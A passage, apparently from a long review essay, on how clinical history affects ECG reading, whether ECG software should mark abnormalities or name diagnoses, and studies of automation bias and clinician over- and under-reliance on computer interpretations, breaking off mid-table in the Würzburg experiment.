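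The effects were larger in Sydney, where Cruz, Edwards and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of clinical history on accuracy of electrocardiograph interpretation*, tested 132 doctors at four emergency departments. The doctors read 30 ECGs covering 10 diagnoses, with three examples of each. The researchers varied at random which ECGs had a helpful history, a misleading history or none. Compared with no history, a helpful one raised scores by 42% and a misleading one lowered them by 34%. Applying those percentages to the scores without a history gives roughly these results out of 10:

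| | Helpful history | No history | Misleading history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors | 8.9 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Junior doctors | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

Senior doctors given a misleading history did no better than junior doctors given no history. The history affected both groups similarly, whereas Hatala's cardiologists had resisted misleading histories fairly well. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the results differ because most of their "senior" doctors were still in specialist training.

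In both experiments the researchers wrote the histories to point toward the right or wrong diagnosis, so the results don't show how often real histories mislead. At the Sydney rates, a history helps on average if it points the right way more than about 45% of the time. For Hatala's residents, if a correct history raised accuracy by 12% and a misleading one lowered it by 25%, histories had to be correct about two-thirds of the time to help on average. Real histories are probably right often enough to meet both thresholds.

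The way the Sydney study selected its ECGs also weakens the argument for marking. The researchers used an ECG only if a cardiologist and a senior emergency doctor, reading it without any history, agreed on the diagnosis. So experts could name the condition from each tracing alone. The history helped less expert readers to recognise a pattern, which good software that names diagnoses could also do. The study didn't test ambiguous tracings.

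Other experiments have found little or no effect. In a Manchester study, *Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation* (2019), Davies, Harper and colleagues showed nine ECGs to 31 people, about half of them technicians or physiologists. Everyone read each ECG twice, once with the patient's real history and once without. Overall accuracy was about the same either way, and differed significantly for only one ECG, a left bundle branch block in a 65-year-old smoker who was sweating and vomiting. The history changed how people's eyes moved over the shape of the waves, but not how they moved between leads. Davies and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Wood and others, in which histories made no significant difference to 10 emergency consultants and 10 students.

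These results don't necessarily conflict with the Canadian and Australian ones. Real histories suggest a diagnosis less strongly than histories written to do so, and the Manchester readers may have remembered the tracings the second time. Context probably helps an ordinary reader of an ordinary ECG a little, but there is a risk of serious error when the history is wrong.

Clinicians don't always have the context either. A cardiologist sitting in an office over-reading yesterday's ECGs may have no more information about the patient than the machine had. Davies and colleagues report that over-readers are more likely than the first reader to accept a wrong computer interpretation, and suggest this may be because they lack access to the patient or the history.

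### The value of a reader who hasn't heard the story

If a patient's history can mislead a doctor, an ECG reading made without it can be useful. When a patient with a blocked artery describes what sounds like indigestion, the doctor may expect the ECG to show little wrong. A program that receives only the tracing isn't influenced by that description, so any error it makes will have a different cause.

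The patient's history can even change which findings a human reader reports. Hatala and colleagues found that it affected how often people listed ECG features that fitted the correct diagnosis and features that fitted the wrong one. Readers who already know the history may therefore disagree about a finding such as "ST elevation, V2 to V4", which supporters of marking treat as something everyone can agree on before interpretation starts.

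Cruz and colleagues mention one way to protect human readers, which is to interpret the ECG first without the history and then with it. They add that there is little evidence for choosing one protective strategy over another. Software that receives only the tracing provides the first reading without taking any of the doctor's time. Doctors benefit only if they look again when its reading differs from theirs, and don't dismiss it because it doesn't fit the history.

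This is an argument for withholding patient context from the software, and it applies equally whether the software names diagnoses or marks abnormalities. If a patient describes indigestion, the label "STEMI" might make the doctor reconsider, but so might a highlight on three leads.

### Why marking needs context too

Even if software without patient context should not name conditions, it doesn't follow that it should mark abnormalities instead, because what counts as abnormal also depends on the patient.

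ST elevation in leads V2 and V3 is usually considered abnormal from 0.25 millivolts in men under 40, 0.2 in older men and 0.15 in women. An elevation of 0.2 millivolts in V3 is therefore within the limit for a man of 30 but abnormal in a man of 50 or a woman of any age. Software that marks it as abnormal in all three patients is wrong about the younger man, just as software that names a heart attack may be.

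Age and sex are easy to supply, and the Shanghai group's latest anomaly detector uses them. Drug histories and earlier ECGs are harder to supply. Digitalis is expected to change the ST segment, but the same changes are worrying in a patient who isn't taking it. In Utrecht, many of DELTAnet's needless "acute" labels went to patients who already had the abnormality on an earlier ECG. Highlighting the abnormality would have been accurate but no more useful than the label. Highlighting the football player's T waves would also have been a false alarm.

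Only measurements, such as "the ST segment in V3 is 0.2 millivolts above baseline", don't depend on patient context at all. If a lack of context rules out naming a diagnosis, then strictly speaking it also rules out calling anything abnormal, and the software can report only numbers, which few doctors would want.

A lack of patient context causes mistakes whether the AI marks abnormalities or names diagnoses. Advocates of marking can still argue that its errors have less serious consequences, since a needless highlight takes a few seconds to dismiss, whereas a false "STEMI" can bring in the catheterisation team at night. A doctor can also check a mark against the tracing. Both are good reasons to prefer marks in some settings.

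### Giving the machine the patient's story

The obvious reply to P17 is to give the software the missing information. Programs could make some use of it long before neural networks. Pipberger's later programs attached a probability to each diagnosis, and such a calculation can include a prior probability, which is how common the diagnosis is among similar patients. Suppose a tracing fits a heart attack twice as well as it fits early repolarisation. If the two are equally common, the chance of a heart attack is 67%. If early repolarisation is 20 times as common, the chance falls to 9%. A hospital could in principle set different priors for its emergency department and its check-up clinic, and the same tracing would get a different diagnosis in each.

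The Acute Cardiac Ischemia Time-Insensitive Predictive Instrument (ACI-TIPI) is the best-tested older system that used information about the individual patient. *A tool for judging coronary care unit admission appropriateness* (1991) introduced it to estimate the likelihood of acute cardiac ischaemia. Staff enter the patient's age and sex, whether they have pain in the chest or left arm, and whether that pain is the main complaint. The ECG machine adds its own analysis of the waves and prints a probability from 0% to 100% at the top of the tracing.

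*Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) reports a trial with 10,689 patients at 10 American emergency departments. The ECG machines printed the probability of acute cardiac ischaemia for some patients and not for others. The clearest benefit was among patients without ischaemia whom residents saw unsupervised. With the probability, residents sent 56% of these patients home, compared with 45% without it, and admitted 10% to a coronary care unit instead of 14%. Among patients who had a heart attack or unstable angina (chest pain that may lead to a heart attack), doctors admitted 96% to a suitable unit with or without the probability.

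This is fairly good evidence that naming a condition, when informed by some patient context, can reduce unnecessary admissions without causing doctors to send sick patients home. The benefits varied with how many beds of each type a hospital had and whether the doctor was supervised, though some of these differences could have been due to chance.

*Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals* (Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues, 2006) reports a later trial in rural Colorado that found no clear benefit. Eleven sites switched the instrument on and off in alternate months, and the researchers compared 1,861 patients. Doctors diagnosed or ruled out a heart attack correctly 89.0% of the time with the probability and 86.8% without it, not a significant difference. Wrong diagnoses of a heart attack fell from 13.2% of all patients to 9.7%, but missed heart attacks rose from none to 1.3%.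 The numbers were too small to show whether either change was real. Some doctors never saw the probability because the machine printed it on a second copy of the ECG, and staff could skip the step that produced it.

ACI-TIPI, like any software that uses patient context, can lead a doctor to count the same symptom twice. Its printed probability already takes chest pain into account, but a doctor who treats it as a reading of the ECG alone may raise it again because of the pain. In the earlier example, suppose the patient's symptoms raised the chance of a STEMI from 1% to 30%, and a positive ECG then raised it to 87%. A doctor who adjusted the 87% for the symptoms again would arrive at 99.7%. To avoid this, the doctor has to know exactly what information the software used to calculate the probability.

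### Giving the doctor the records instead

Software can also collect the context and give it to the doctor without offering a diagnosis, as the system in Tianjin does. Guo and colleagues trained it to search a patient's records for anything that might help explain the ECG, such as a drug, an abnormal blood test or an ultrasound result. The doctor sees these as short labels on the same screen as the current and earlier ECGs, along with a list of standard terms for writing the report.

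The 19 doctors correctly diagnosed an average of 30.2% of the 50 ECGs without the labels. Two weeks later, they read the same ECGs with the labels and averaged 36.2%, or three more correct out of 50. The 14 trainees improved from 24.3% to 30.9%. The five cardiologists went from 46.8% to 51.2%, which could easily have been chance. The doctors did not improve significantly on the 10 life-threatening diagnoses.

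The labels may not have caused the improvement. Everyone read the ECGs without labels first, and no comparison group read them twice without labels. The doctors didn't know the ECGs were the same, but they may have recognised some or improved with practice. The labels could also hint at the answer, as a list of the patient's drugs might have done for one of the test diagnoses, a long QT interval caused by amiodarone. Doctors would have such hints on a ward too, but some of the extra correct answers may have come from the records and not from better reading of the ECGs.

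With the labels, the average cardiologist correctly read 9.4 ECGs they had misread before, but misread 7.2 they had read correctly. For trainees the figures were 6.9 and 4.0. The extra information seems to have misled the cardiologists almost as often as it helped them. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, because doctors don't always give the same reading twice. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which three cardiologists read 52 ECGs with no clinical information and again three weeks later with a history. The diagnosis changed for 14% of the ECGs.

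### Using health records to choose whom to test

*TARGET-AI*, a recent paper by Oikonomou, Batinica and colleagues, describes a system built at Yale that uses patients' records to decide whose ECGs to check for structural heart disease. One model analyses each patient's health record over time and picks out those likely enough to have a given condition to be worth screening. A second model then looks for that condition on the ECG. The team trained the first model on 118 million events in the records of 159,322 people, and the second on 754,533 ECG images paired with ultrasound reports.

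The record model improves the results by raising the pre-test probability, as Bayes' rule predicts. According to the summary in *ML/AI Journal Club* (2026), this targeted screening was compared with testing everyone in a group of 5,198 people, and it produced between 77 and 715 fewer false positives across 26 conditions, with a median of 303. It also reduced false positives in 33,518 British volunteers and 3,628 American hospital patients.

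Any system that tests fewer people will produce fewer false alarms, but it may also miss more cases. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. It rose for every condition, by a median of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so on this measure the drop in false alarms outweighed any additional missed cases. But the F1 score gives both kinds of error equal weight, and a patient with valve disease might consider a missed diagnosis worse than a false alarm.

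A cruder way to raise the pre-test probability is to broaden the diagnosis. The rECHOmmend network reports a single result for several structural heart problems together, because more people have at least one of them than have any particular one. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that about 42% of the network's positive results are correct when its threshold is set to find 90% of cases. A positive result is more reliable for the combined group, but the doctor has to find out which problem the patient has.

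Including patient context in the training data doesn't make up for its absence when a model reads a new ECG. ICT Health's *ECG foundation model predicts heart disease with less data* (September 2026) described ECG-CLIP, which researchers at Scripps trained on more than 1.7 million ECGs paired with clinicians' notes. The notes can help a model learn what to look for, but if it later receives only the tracing, it will still give the same output for two patients with the same tracing.

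### An AI that asks for what it needs

In all these systems, somebody has decided in advance what information the software gets. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO decides for itself what to ask. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how they tested an early version on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

1. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.
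2. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file. It reveals a finding only in answer to a specific request, and refuses to interpret test results.
3. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. One of them keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another chooses the tests that would best separate them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis.
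4. When the panel is certain enough, it names the condition.

The list of probabilities serves the same purpose as the priors in Pipberger's type of program, but the probabilities change throughout the consultation. The member who argues against the leading diagnosis is there to reduce anchoring, which a misleading history seems to cause in human readers.

Microsoft published a fuller study in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians who could not. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

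These results are strong evidence that a machine can use patient context. The emergency cases are the most relevant because they more closely resemble the patients who get an urgent ECG. The physicians worked alone, without specialist colleagues, but many doctors also first read an ECG that way at night.

The study provides less evidence about reading ECGs, because the gatekeeper answers in words. If MAI-DxO orders an ECG, it presumably receives a description such as "ST elevation in V2 to V4" and not the tracing, so it makes a diagnosis from abnormalities that something else has already marked. Supporters of marking want the machine to mark the abnormalities and the doctor to make the diagnosis, but on these cases the machine was better than the doctors at diagnosis.

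The simulated patients were also unusually reliable. The gatekeeper answered from a case file and made up any missing result to fit the rest of the case. Real patients forget their medicines or describe a heart attack as heartburn. The scores don't show how well the system copes with the kind of misleading information that made the Sydney doctors lose a third of their marks. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that researchers will next test the system on real patients in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

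### What remains once the machine has the context

P17's objection is sound for software that receives only the tracing, as most ECG software in use still does. It is not a reason to reserve diagnosis for humans once a program can read the patient's notes and ask questions. Anyone who still wanted software only to mark abnormalities would then need a different argument, such as that doctors need to keep practising diagnosis.

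Some of the objection still holds for practical reasons. In an emergency, doctors often have to read the first ECG before blood test results are back or anyone has found the patient's records. Even a machine connected to every database in the hospital may then have only an age, a sex and "chest pain". It also lacks the doctor's impression of how ill the patient looks, unless someone types that in.

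Patient context also doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Emergency doctors in the European study of AiTiA MI had plenty of context and were still less accurate than the troponin test alone. A machine with the same information would also be used on patients whom nobody could yet diagnose, so it would need to be able to report that no diagnosis is possible yet.

Giving the software patient context also has a drawback, because its reading is then no longer independent of the patient's records. If the notes list "indigestion" and both the doctor and the software rely on them, their agreement means less than it appears to. Software could avoid this by giving two results, one from the tracing alone and one that includes the records. A doctor who saw "STEMI" in the first and "STEMI unlikely" in the second would know that the records had changed the result, and could ask the patient about the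 pain again.

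## What clinicians do when the named diagnosis is wrong

Software that names diagnoses will sometimes name the wrong one, even when it has the patient's full records. A wrong diagnosis does much less harm if the clinician notices and rejects it, but a clinician who is quick to reject diagnoses will also reject some correct ones. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines over-reliance as following an AI when it is wrong and under-reliance as overriding it when it is right.

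### Residents with a wrong printout

In 2003 Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti gave 30 internal medicine residents 23 ECGs, split into two equally difficult sets. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) summarises the trial. One group read set A without the computer's interpretation and set B with it, and the other group did the reverse. Two cardiologists decided when the computer was right.

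| | Residents correct without the interpretation | Residents correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer right | 53% | 68% |
| Computer wrong | 57% | 48% |

A correct computer interpretation raised the residents' accuracy by 15 percentage points, and an incorrect one lowered it by nine. Without the interpretation, the residents did about as well on the ECGs the computer misread as on the others, so they had the skill to catch some of its mistakes. Some apparently gave up a correct answer when they saw the wrong one printed. The nine-point drop is only a rough estimate because there were so few residents and tracings.

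An older study by Hillson and others, which Lindow and colleagues also describe, gave simulated cases to primary care physicians. Computer interpretations made them more accurate overall and 25% faster. But two of the ECGs had the wrong rhythm printed on them, and only 24% of the physicians corrected the first error and 10% the second.

A wrong computer diagnosis may also affect treatment without changing how the doctor reads the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), Southern and Arnsten gave 105 residents the same ECG and a short account of a patient with chest pain. Some saw the ECG with no computer interpretation, and others saw it with one that wrongly indicated ischaemia. According to *Article review* (2010), a post on a medical blog, the two groups read the tracing in much the same way. But in one subgroup, 54% of those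 who had seen the wrong interpretation advised urgent treatment to reopen an artery, compared with 25% of those who had not. This is weak evidence because it comes from one subgroup and a single tracing, but it suggests that experiments which score only the reading, as most do, could miss some of the harm.

### The Brno experiment

The largest of these experiments took place at the University Hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic. For *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues collected 9,000 readings from 30 junior doctors. Fifteen were training in cardiology and 15 in other specialties, such as haematology and gastroenterology. All worked shifts in the emergency department, where they regularly read ECGs.

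Each doctor read the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals:

- With no proposal, the doctor wrote down a diagnosis.
- With one proposal, the doctor either confirmed it or dismissed it and wrote another. Half the proposals were deliberately wrong.
- With four proposals, the doctor picked one. Exactly one of the four was always correct.

Half the doctors started without proposals and half with a single proposal, and everyone did the four-proposal round last. The doctors had no time limit, no information about the patients and no feedback until the end. Two cardiologists graded the answers as correct, almost correct, incorrect or dangerously incorrect. For example, one ECG showed a heart attack together with right bundle branch block. An answer that mentioned only the block was graded dangerously incorrect because the patient would have missed urgent treatment.

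| | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct proposal | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Accepted a wrong proposal | 30.7% | 42.3% |

The doctors distinguished correct proposals from wrong ones to a considerable extent. Still, the cardiology fellows accepted nearly one wrong proposal in three. The other fellows accepted a larger share, although the difference could have been chance (p = 0.13). Some of these doctors would presumably have made the same mistake unaided, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many mistakes the proposals caused.

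### A drop of 43%, but from what?

In 2018 Bond and colleagues published a second analysis of these readings, *Automation bias in medicine*. Its abstract reports that when the proposed diagnosis was wrong, accuracy "dropped by 43.20% and 58.95%" among cardiology fellows and other fellows respectively. These drops could be relative or in percentage points, and the abstract doesn't state what they were measured against.

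Figures from a talk that Bond gave the same year, *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, show that the drops are in percentage points and compare wrong proposals with correct ones. The cardiology fellows were right 84.86% of the time with a correct proposal and 41.66% with a wrong one, a difference of exactly 43.20 points. The other fellows scored 86.38% and 27.43%, a difference of exactly 58.95 points.

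Wrong advice did much less harm than the headline figures suggest, because most of the gap that Bond and colleagues reported between right and wrong advice comes from how much the right advice helped. *Data analysis of diagnostic accuracies in 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2015) gives unaided scores, apparently for the same 100 ECGs and almost the same doctors. Without advice, cardiology fellows were fully correct 48.9% of the time and the others 35.9%. Compared with those scores, wrong proposals lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points in cardiology and eight in the other specialties, while right proposals raised it by about 36 and 50.

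Rejecting a wrong proposal did not always lead to a fully correct diagnosis. When the proposal was wrong, the cardiology fellows accepted it for 31% of ECGs and gave a fully correct diagnosis for 42%. For the remaining 27% or so, they rejected the proposal but gave a diagnosis that was not fully correct.

The doctors' confidence was also a poor guide to who was wrong. On a scale of 1 to 10, cardiology fellows who got the diagnosis right averaged 8.4 when the proposal agreed with them and 7.8 when it was wrong, so a wrong proposal lowered the confidence even of those who rejected it. Across all readings, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bond and colleagues tried to predict whether each answer was right from the doctor's confidence, experience and specialty. Their best model was correct 64.7% of the time, less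 than seven percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A hospital that asked for a second opinion only when a doctor felt unsure would miss many of the errors.

### How often the software has to be right

These figures make it possible to work out how good a program has to be before its named diagnoses do more good than harm. Call the clinician's unaided accuracy u, accuracy with correct advice c and accuracy with wrong advice w. If the program is right a share r of the time, the clinician's accuracy with the program is:

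r × c + (1 − r) × w

Naming helps when this is greater than u, which happens when:

r > (u − w) / (c − w)

| | Unaided (u) | Correct advice (c) | Wrong advice (w) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology fellows | 48.9% | 84.9% | 41.7% | 17% |
| Other fellows | 35.9% | 86.4% | 27.4% | 14% |

On these numbers, a program that was right on only one ECG in five would still have made the fellows more accurate overall, because a correct diagnosis helped them much more than a wrong one hurt them.

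The real break-even point is probably higher. Without a proposal, the doctors had to write the whole diagnosis themselves and lost the top grade if they left out a minor detail. With a correct proposal, they could earn that grade by confirming it. If "almost correct" answers counted too, unaided accuracy would be 70.1% for the cardiology fellows and 55.0% for the others. Scores with a single proposal would also rise. Suppose, for illustration, that the cardiology fellows then scored 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Their break-even point would be (70 − 55) / (90 − 55), or 43%.

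The unaided scores also come from a separate paper, but they fit the later data well. The 2017 analysis gives an odds ratio of 1.40 for reading without a proposal, apparently compared with reading with a wrong one. With wrong advice, the two groups averaged about 35%. Multiplying the corresponding odds by 1.40 gives 42%, which is also the average of the two unaided scores.

The threshold is higher for Tsai's residents. The formula needs a small change for them because their unaided accuracy differed slightly between the ECGs the computer got right and those it got wrong. Right advice raised their accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by nine, so naming a diagnosis would help if the computer was right more than 9 / (15 + 9) of the time, or about 38%. The conventional program that Kraik and colleagues tested in Poland misread about 39% of tracings, so its accuracy of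 about 61% would exceed this threshold too.

But accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose an error the software causes is ten times as serious as one it prevents, perhaps because a healthy patient is sent for an invasive procedure. For the cardiology fellows, every 100 wrong proposals would then do 72 units of harm, and every 100 right ones would do 36 units of good. The break-even point would rise from 17% to 67%, and the Polish program would fall short of it.

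A program well above the break-even point can also be more accurate than the doctor using it. If the program were right on 90% of ECGs, both groups of Brno fellows would be right on about 81%, according to the formula. In every 100 ECGs, the cardiology fellows would wrongly accept three proposals and wrongly reject nine, so under-reliance would be the more common failure even among doctors who readily show automation bias. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* reports that in recent controlled studies of AI second opinions, people also ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

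All these thresholds compare a named diagnosis with no help at all. They don't show whether a marked finding would have helped more.

### Four suggestions instead of one

The Brno doctors did better with four proposed diagnoses than with none. Novotny and colleagues suggest that several options keep a doctor from anchoring on one and encourage more deliberate reasoning. They recommend that ECG machines print more than one diagnosis.

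The experiment can't support that recommendation on its own. Before the doctors got the four proposals, they had read the same ECGs twice and had seen the correct diagnosis as a single proposal for half of them. The correct answer was also always on the list. The odds ratios imply that accuracy with four proposals was about 70%. A doctor who knows the diagnosis for 42% of ECGs, the average for these doctors, would score 71% by ruling out two of the three wrong options on each remaining ECG and guessing between the last two, so the multiple-choice format alone could explain the whole improvement.

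Real software will often leave the correct diagnosis off its list. In the test of the Interactive Progressive-based Interpretation system, the suggestions included it in only 38% of readings. Showing several diagnoses still deserves a trial, because the Shanghai group's cardiologists improved when they saw a real program's five most likely diagnoses. A fair test would show some doctors a program's first choice and others the same program's first four, and would include cases where all four are wrong.

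### When errors are rare

Few doctors would tolerate a program that was wrong half the time. Conventional software is usually wrong less often, and newer software may be wrong on only a few ECGs in a hundred. A doctor using the newer software will see fewer errors but could catch a smaller share of them.

Part of the reason is that when wrong proposals are rare, most rejections are mistaken. The Brno cardiology fellows rejected 69% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones. A doctor with those habits is justified in about 87% of rejections when half the proposals are wrong, but in only 12% when 2% are wrong. After a few months in which seven out of eight rejections are mistaken, a sensible doctor will reject fewer proposals. That improves accuracy on most days but makes the rare serious error more likely to get through.

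Attention may also slip when there are few errors to find. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and others that tried to build trust in the AI before testing it. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were 80% accurate when the suggestion was correct and 20% accurate when it was wrong, while very experienced ones were 82% and 46% accurate. The same comparison in Brno gave a gap of 59 points for the non-cardiologists and 43 for the cardiology fellows, against about 60 and 37 here, so the radiologists don't seem to have been much easier to mislead after a run of correct suggestions. But rating a mammogram for suspicion is a different task from reading an ECG, and nobody tested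 a group that met errors from the start.

A good program's errors also tend to fall on difficult cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a test in which pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, used a current AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 93 of the 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong output. But in 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 were changes from right to wrong, so counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it.

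Only 12 readings went from right to wrong, compared with 477 that went from wrong to right, but 12 is less reassuring as a share of the AI errors that the pathologists could have caught. In the 120 cases that the AI got wrong, the pathologists gave a correct final diagnosis in 26 and a different wrong answer from the AI's in one. Those 27 cases and the 12 that went from right to wrong add up to 39, the most that they can have read correctly without help. They therefore switched to a wrong diagnosis in at least 31% of the cases that they had first read correctly. Some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same slide.

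Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), reports that pathologists abandoned a correct first assessment after wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to increase the resulting loss of accuracy. More experienced pathologists depended less on the system, as in the mammography test.

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, which about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower in diagnostic reasoning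 than those whose version had none. Like Bond's 43 points, this result compares wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI.

These experiments used newer systems than the one in Brno, but none involved ECGs. In a registered experiment, *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (2025), physicians and medical students are to diagnose ECGs without help and then diagnose others with a state-of-the-art program, which will give explanations to a randomly chosen group of them. The unaided round always comes first, so any improvement with the AI could be partly due to practice. The random assignment should still give a fair test of the explanations.

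### False atrial fibrillation in Swedish primary care

Routine records show what happens with real patients and errors that nobody planted. Lindow and colleagues studied all 31 primary care centres in Region Kronoberg in southern Sweden, which use the same ECG software. Between January and June 2016, the software reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter in 988 patients. Flutter is a related rhythm in which the atria beat very fast but regularly. Both raise the risk of stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

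Two experienced readers checked the 988 ECGs, and a third checked those they thought were wrong. The software had made a mistake in 89 patients, or 9%. It was wrong about 7% of the time when it named fibrillation and 34% when it named flutter. About half the errors came from extra heartbeats, which make a normal rhythm irregular, and others came from interference. In one patient, movement of the left leg had produced ripples that the software misread as flutter waves. Lead I, which uses only the two arms, was clean, so a careful reader could have spotted the error.

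The primary care doctors recorded their own interpretation for 77 of the 89 patients. They corrected the software in 41 cases and accepted its mistake in 36 (47%). Twelve patients wrongly started anticoagulants. Ten patients went to an emergency department because of the false diagnosis, and one was referred for cardioversion, a procedure to restore a normal rhythm.

Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding among the 12 patients, but the group was too small to show that the mistake was harmless. At the rates they cite, 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, 12 patients would be expected to have about one every two to three years. Five of the 12 later got the right diagnosis, either at a follow-up or from the regional service that supervises anticoagulant treatment. A false diagnosis that nobody corrects can stay in a patient's records and influence later care.

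It is troubling that nearly half the errors went uncorrected, because atrial fibrillation is defined by the tracing itself and is supposed to be one of the safer diagnoses for software to name. Some errors were hard to spot. In one ECG, for example, small P waves showed up mainly in lead V1. The patients' symptoms offered little help, since about half had come for a routine visit and only 3% had palpitations. The doctors asked a cardiologist in nine cases, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time.

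Hospital doctors seem to catch more of these mistakes. Lindow and colleagues cite two hospital studies in which doctors left 24% and 15% of false diagnoses uncorrected. The programs and patients differed, but greater experience with ECGs is a likely explanation.

The Swedish figure is close to the 42% of wrong proposals that the non-cardiologists accepted in Brno, even though the Brno software was wrong five times as often. If rare errors were much harder to catch, the two figures might have differed more. The comparison is crude, because the Brno proposals covered every kind of abnormality and the Swedish doctors had the patient in front of them. It remains plausible that clinicians become less vigilant as ECG software improves, but this has been poorly tested.

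Lindow and colleagues also looked at patient records only where the software's diagnosis was wrong, so they can't say how often doctors rejected a correct diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. They didn't look for patients whose fibrillation the software had missed.

The 47% would surprise many doctors. Most of the Manchester clinicians whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed distrusted the printed interpretation, and one called it "dangerous". The two groups work in different countries and mostly in different specialties. But a doctor can distrust the printout in general and still accept it on a busy afternoon when the rhythm looks irregular.

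### Who changes the report, and whether they should

At Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, physicians review and edit the ECG software's reports before they become final. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's reports with the final ones for 159,630 ECGs recorded between 2011 and 2023. The 104 physicians who reviewed them changed 31.3% of the reports.

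It is tempting to take this as evidence of careful oversight, since the physicians plainly weren't approving everything. But Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in the text as a change, including a rewording, and nobody independently checked whether the software or the physician was right. Two invented doctors show why that matters. Each reviews 1,000 reports, 100 of which are wrong:

| | Wrong reports changed | Right reports changed | All reports changed |
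|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 90 of 100 | 210 of 900 | 30% |
| Doctor B | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 30% |

Doctors A and B change the same share of reports overall. Doctor A catches nearly every error but also edits many correct reports, perhaps only for style. Doctor B changes 30% of the wrong reports and 30% of the right ones, as would happen if B chose reports at random. Even changing a wrong report doesn't always correct it. The Brno fellows rejected a wrong proposal and wrote another wrong diagnosis.

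A falling change rate is just as hard to interpret. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians changed 42% of the program's reports in 2011 and 2012 but 18% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may be the reason, but their figures show that this can't be the whole explanation. Version 22 of the program produced most of the reports in both 2015–16 and 2019–20. Physicians changed 48% of all reports in the first period and 22% in the second. Whatever the rates for the other versions, physicians must have changed at least 41% of version 22's reports in the first period and at most 33% in the second. The software was the same, so the difference came from the patients, the physicians or the way the physicians worked. The physicians may have stopped making unnecessary edits or may have been reading less carefully.

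The share of reports that physicians changed showed no clear pattern with experience either. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28%. The overall rate also depends on whom the researchers included. They left out physicians who changed more than 95% of their reports, and half the sample came from eight very busy readers.

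In the reports they changed, physicians seem to have disagreed with the software more about heart attacks than about the shape of the trace. They removed "anterior infarct" from 45% of the changed reports containing it and "inferior infarct" from 32%. They removed terms related to ischaemia 39% of the time, compared with 22% for terms describing measurements and patterns. The term they added most often was a finding, "prolonged QT interval". Finding out how often the physicians were right would require independent cardiologists to read a random sample of the ECGs without seeing either version of the report, and to check the heart attack diagnoses against evidence from outside the tracing.

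## Marking and naming compared for accuracy, attention and skill

Only one published ECG experiment seems to have tested marked abnormalities and named diagnoses against each other, and it was small.

### The Würzburg experiment

In *Tell Me or Show Me?* (2025), Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues asked 23 physicians at the University Hospital in Würzburg, Germany, to diagnose nine ECGs from a teaching website. The paper describes them as anaesthesiologists, with just under four years' work experience on average. Each physician read three ECGs with no support, three with coloured highlights on the segments that mattered for the diagnosis, and three with a full written diagnosis. Every ECG appeared equally often in each form. The physicians had no time limit and no information about the patients.

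The researchers told the participants that a very good but imperfect algorithm had produced the support, although the support was always correct. An experienced anaesthesiologist, who didn't know which form of the ECG each answer came from, gave one point for a correct diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one.

| | No support | Marked segments | Written diagnosis |
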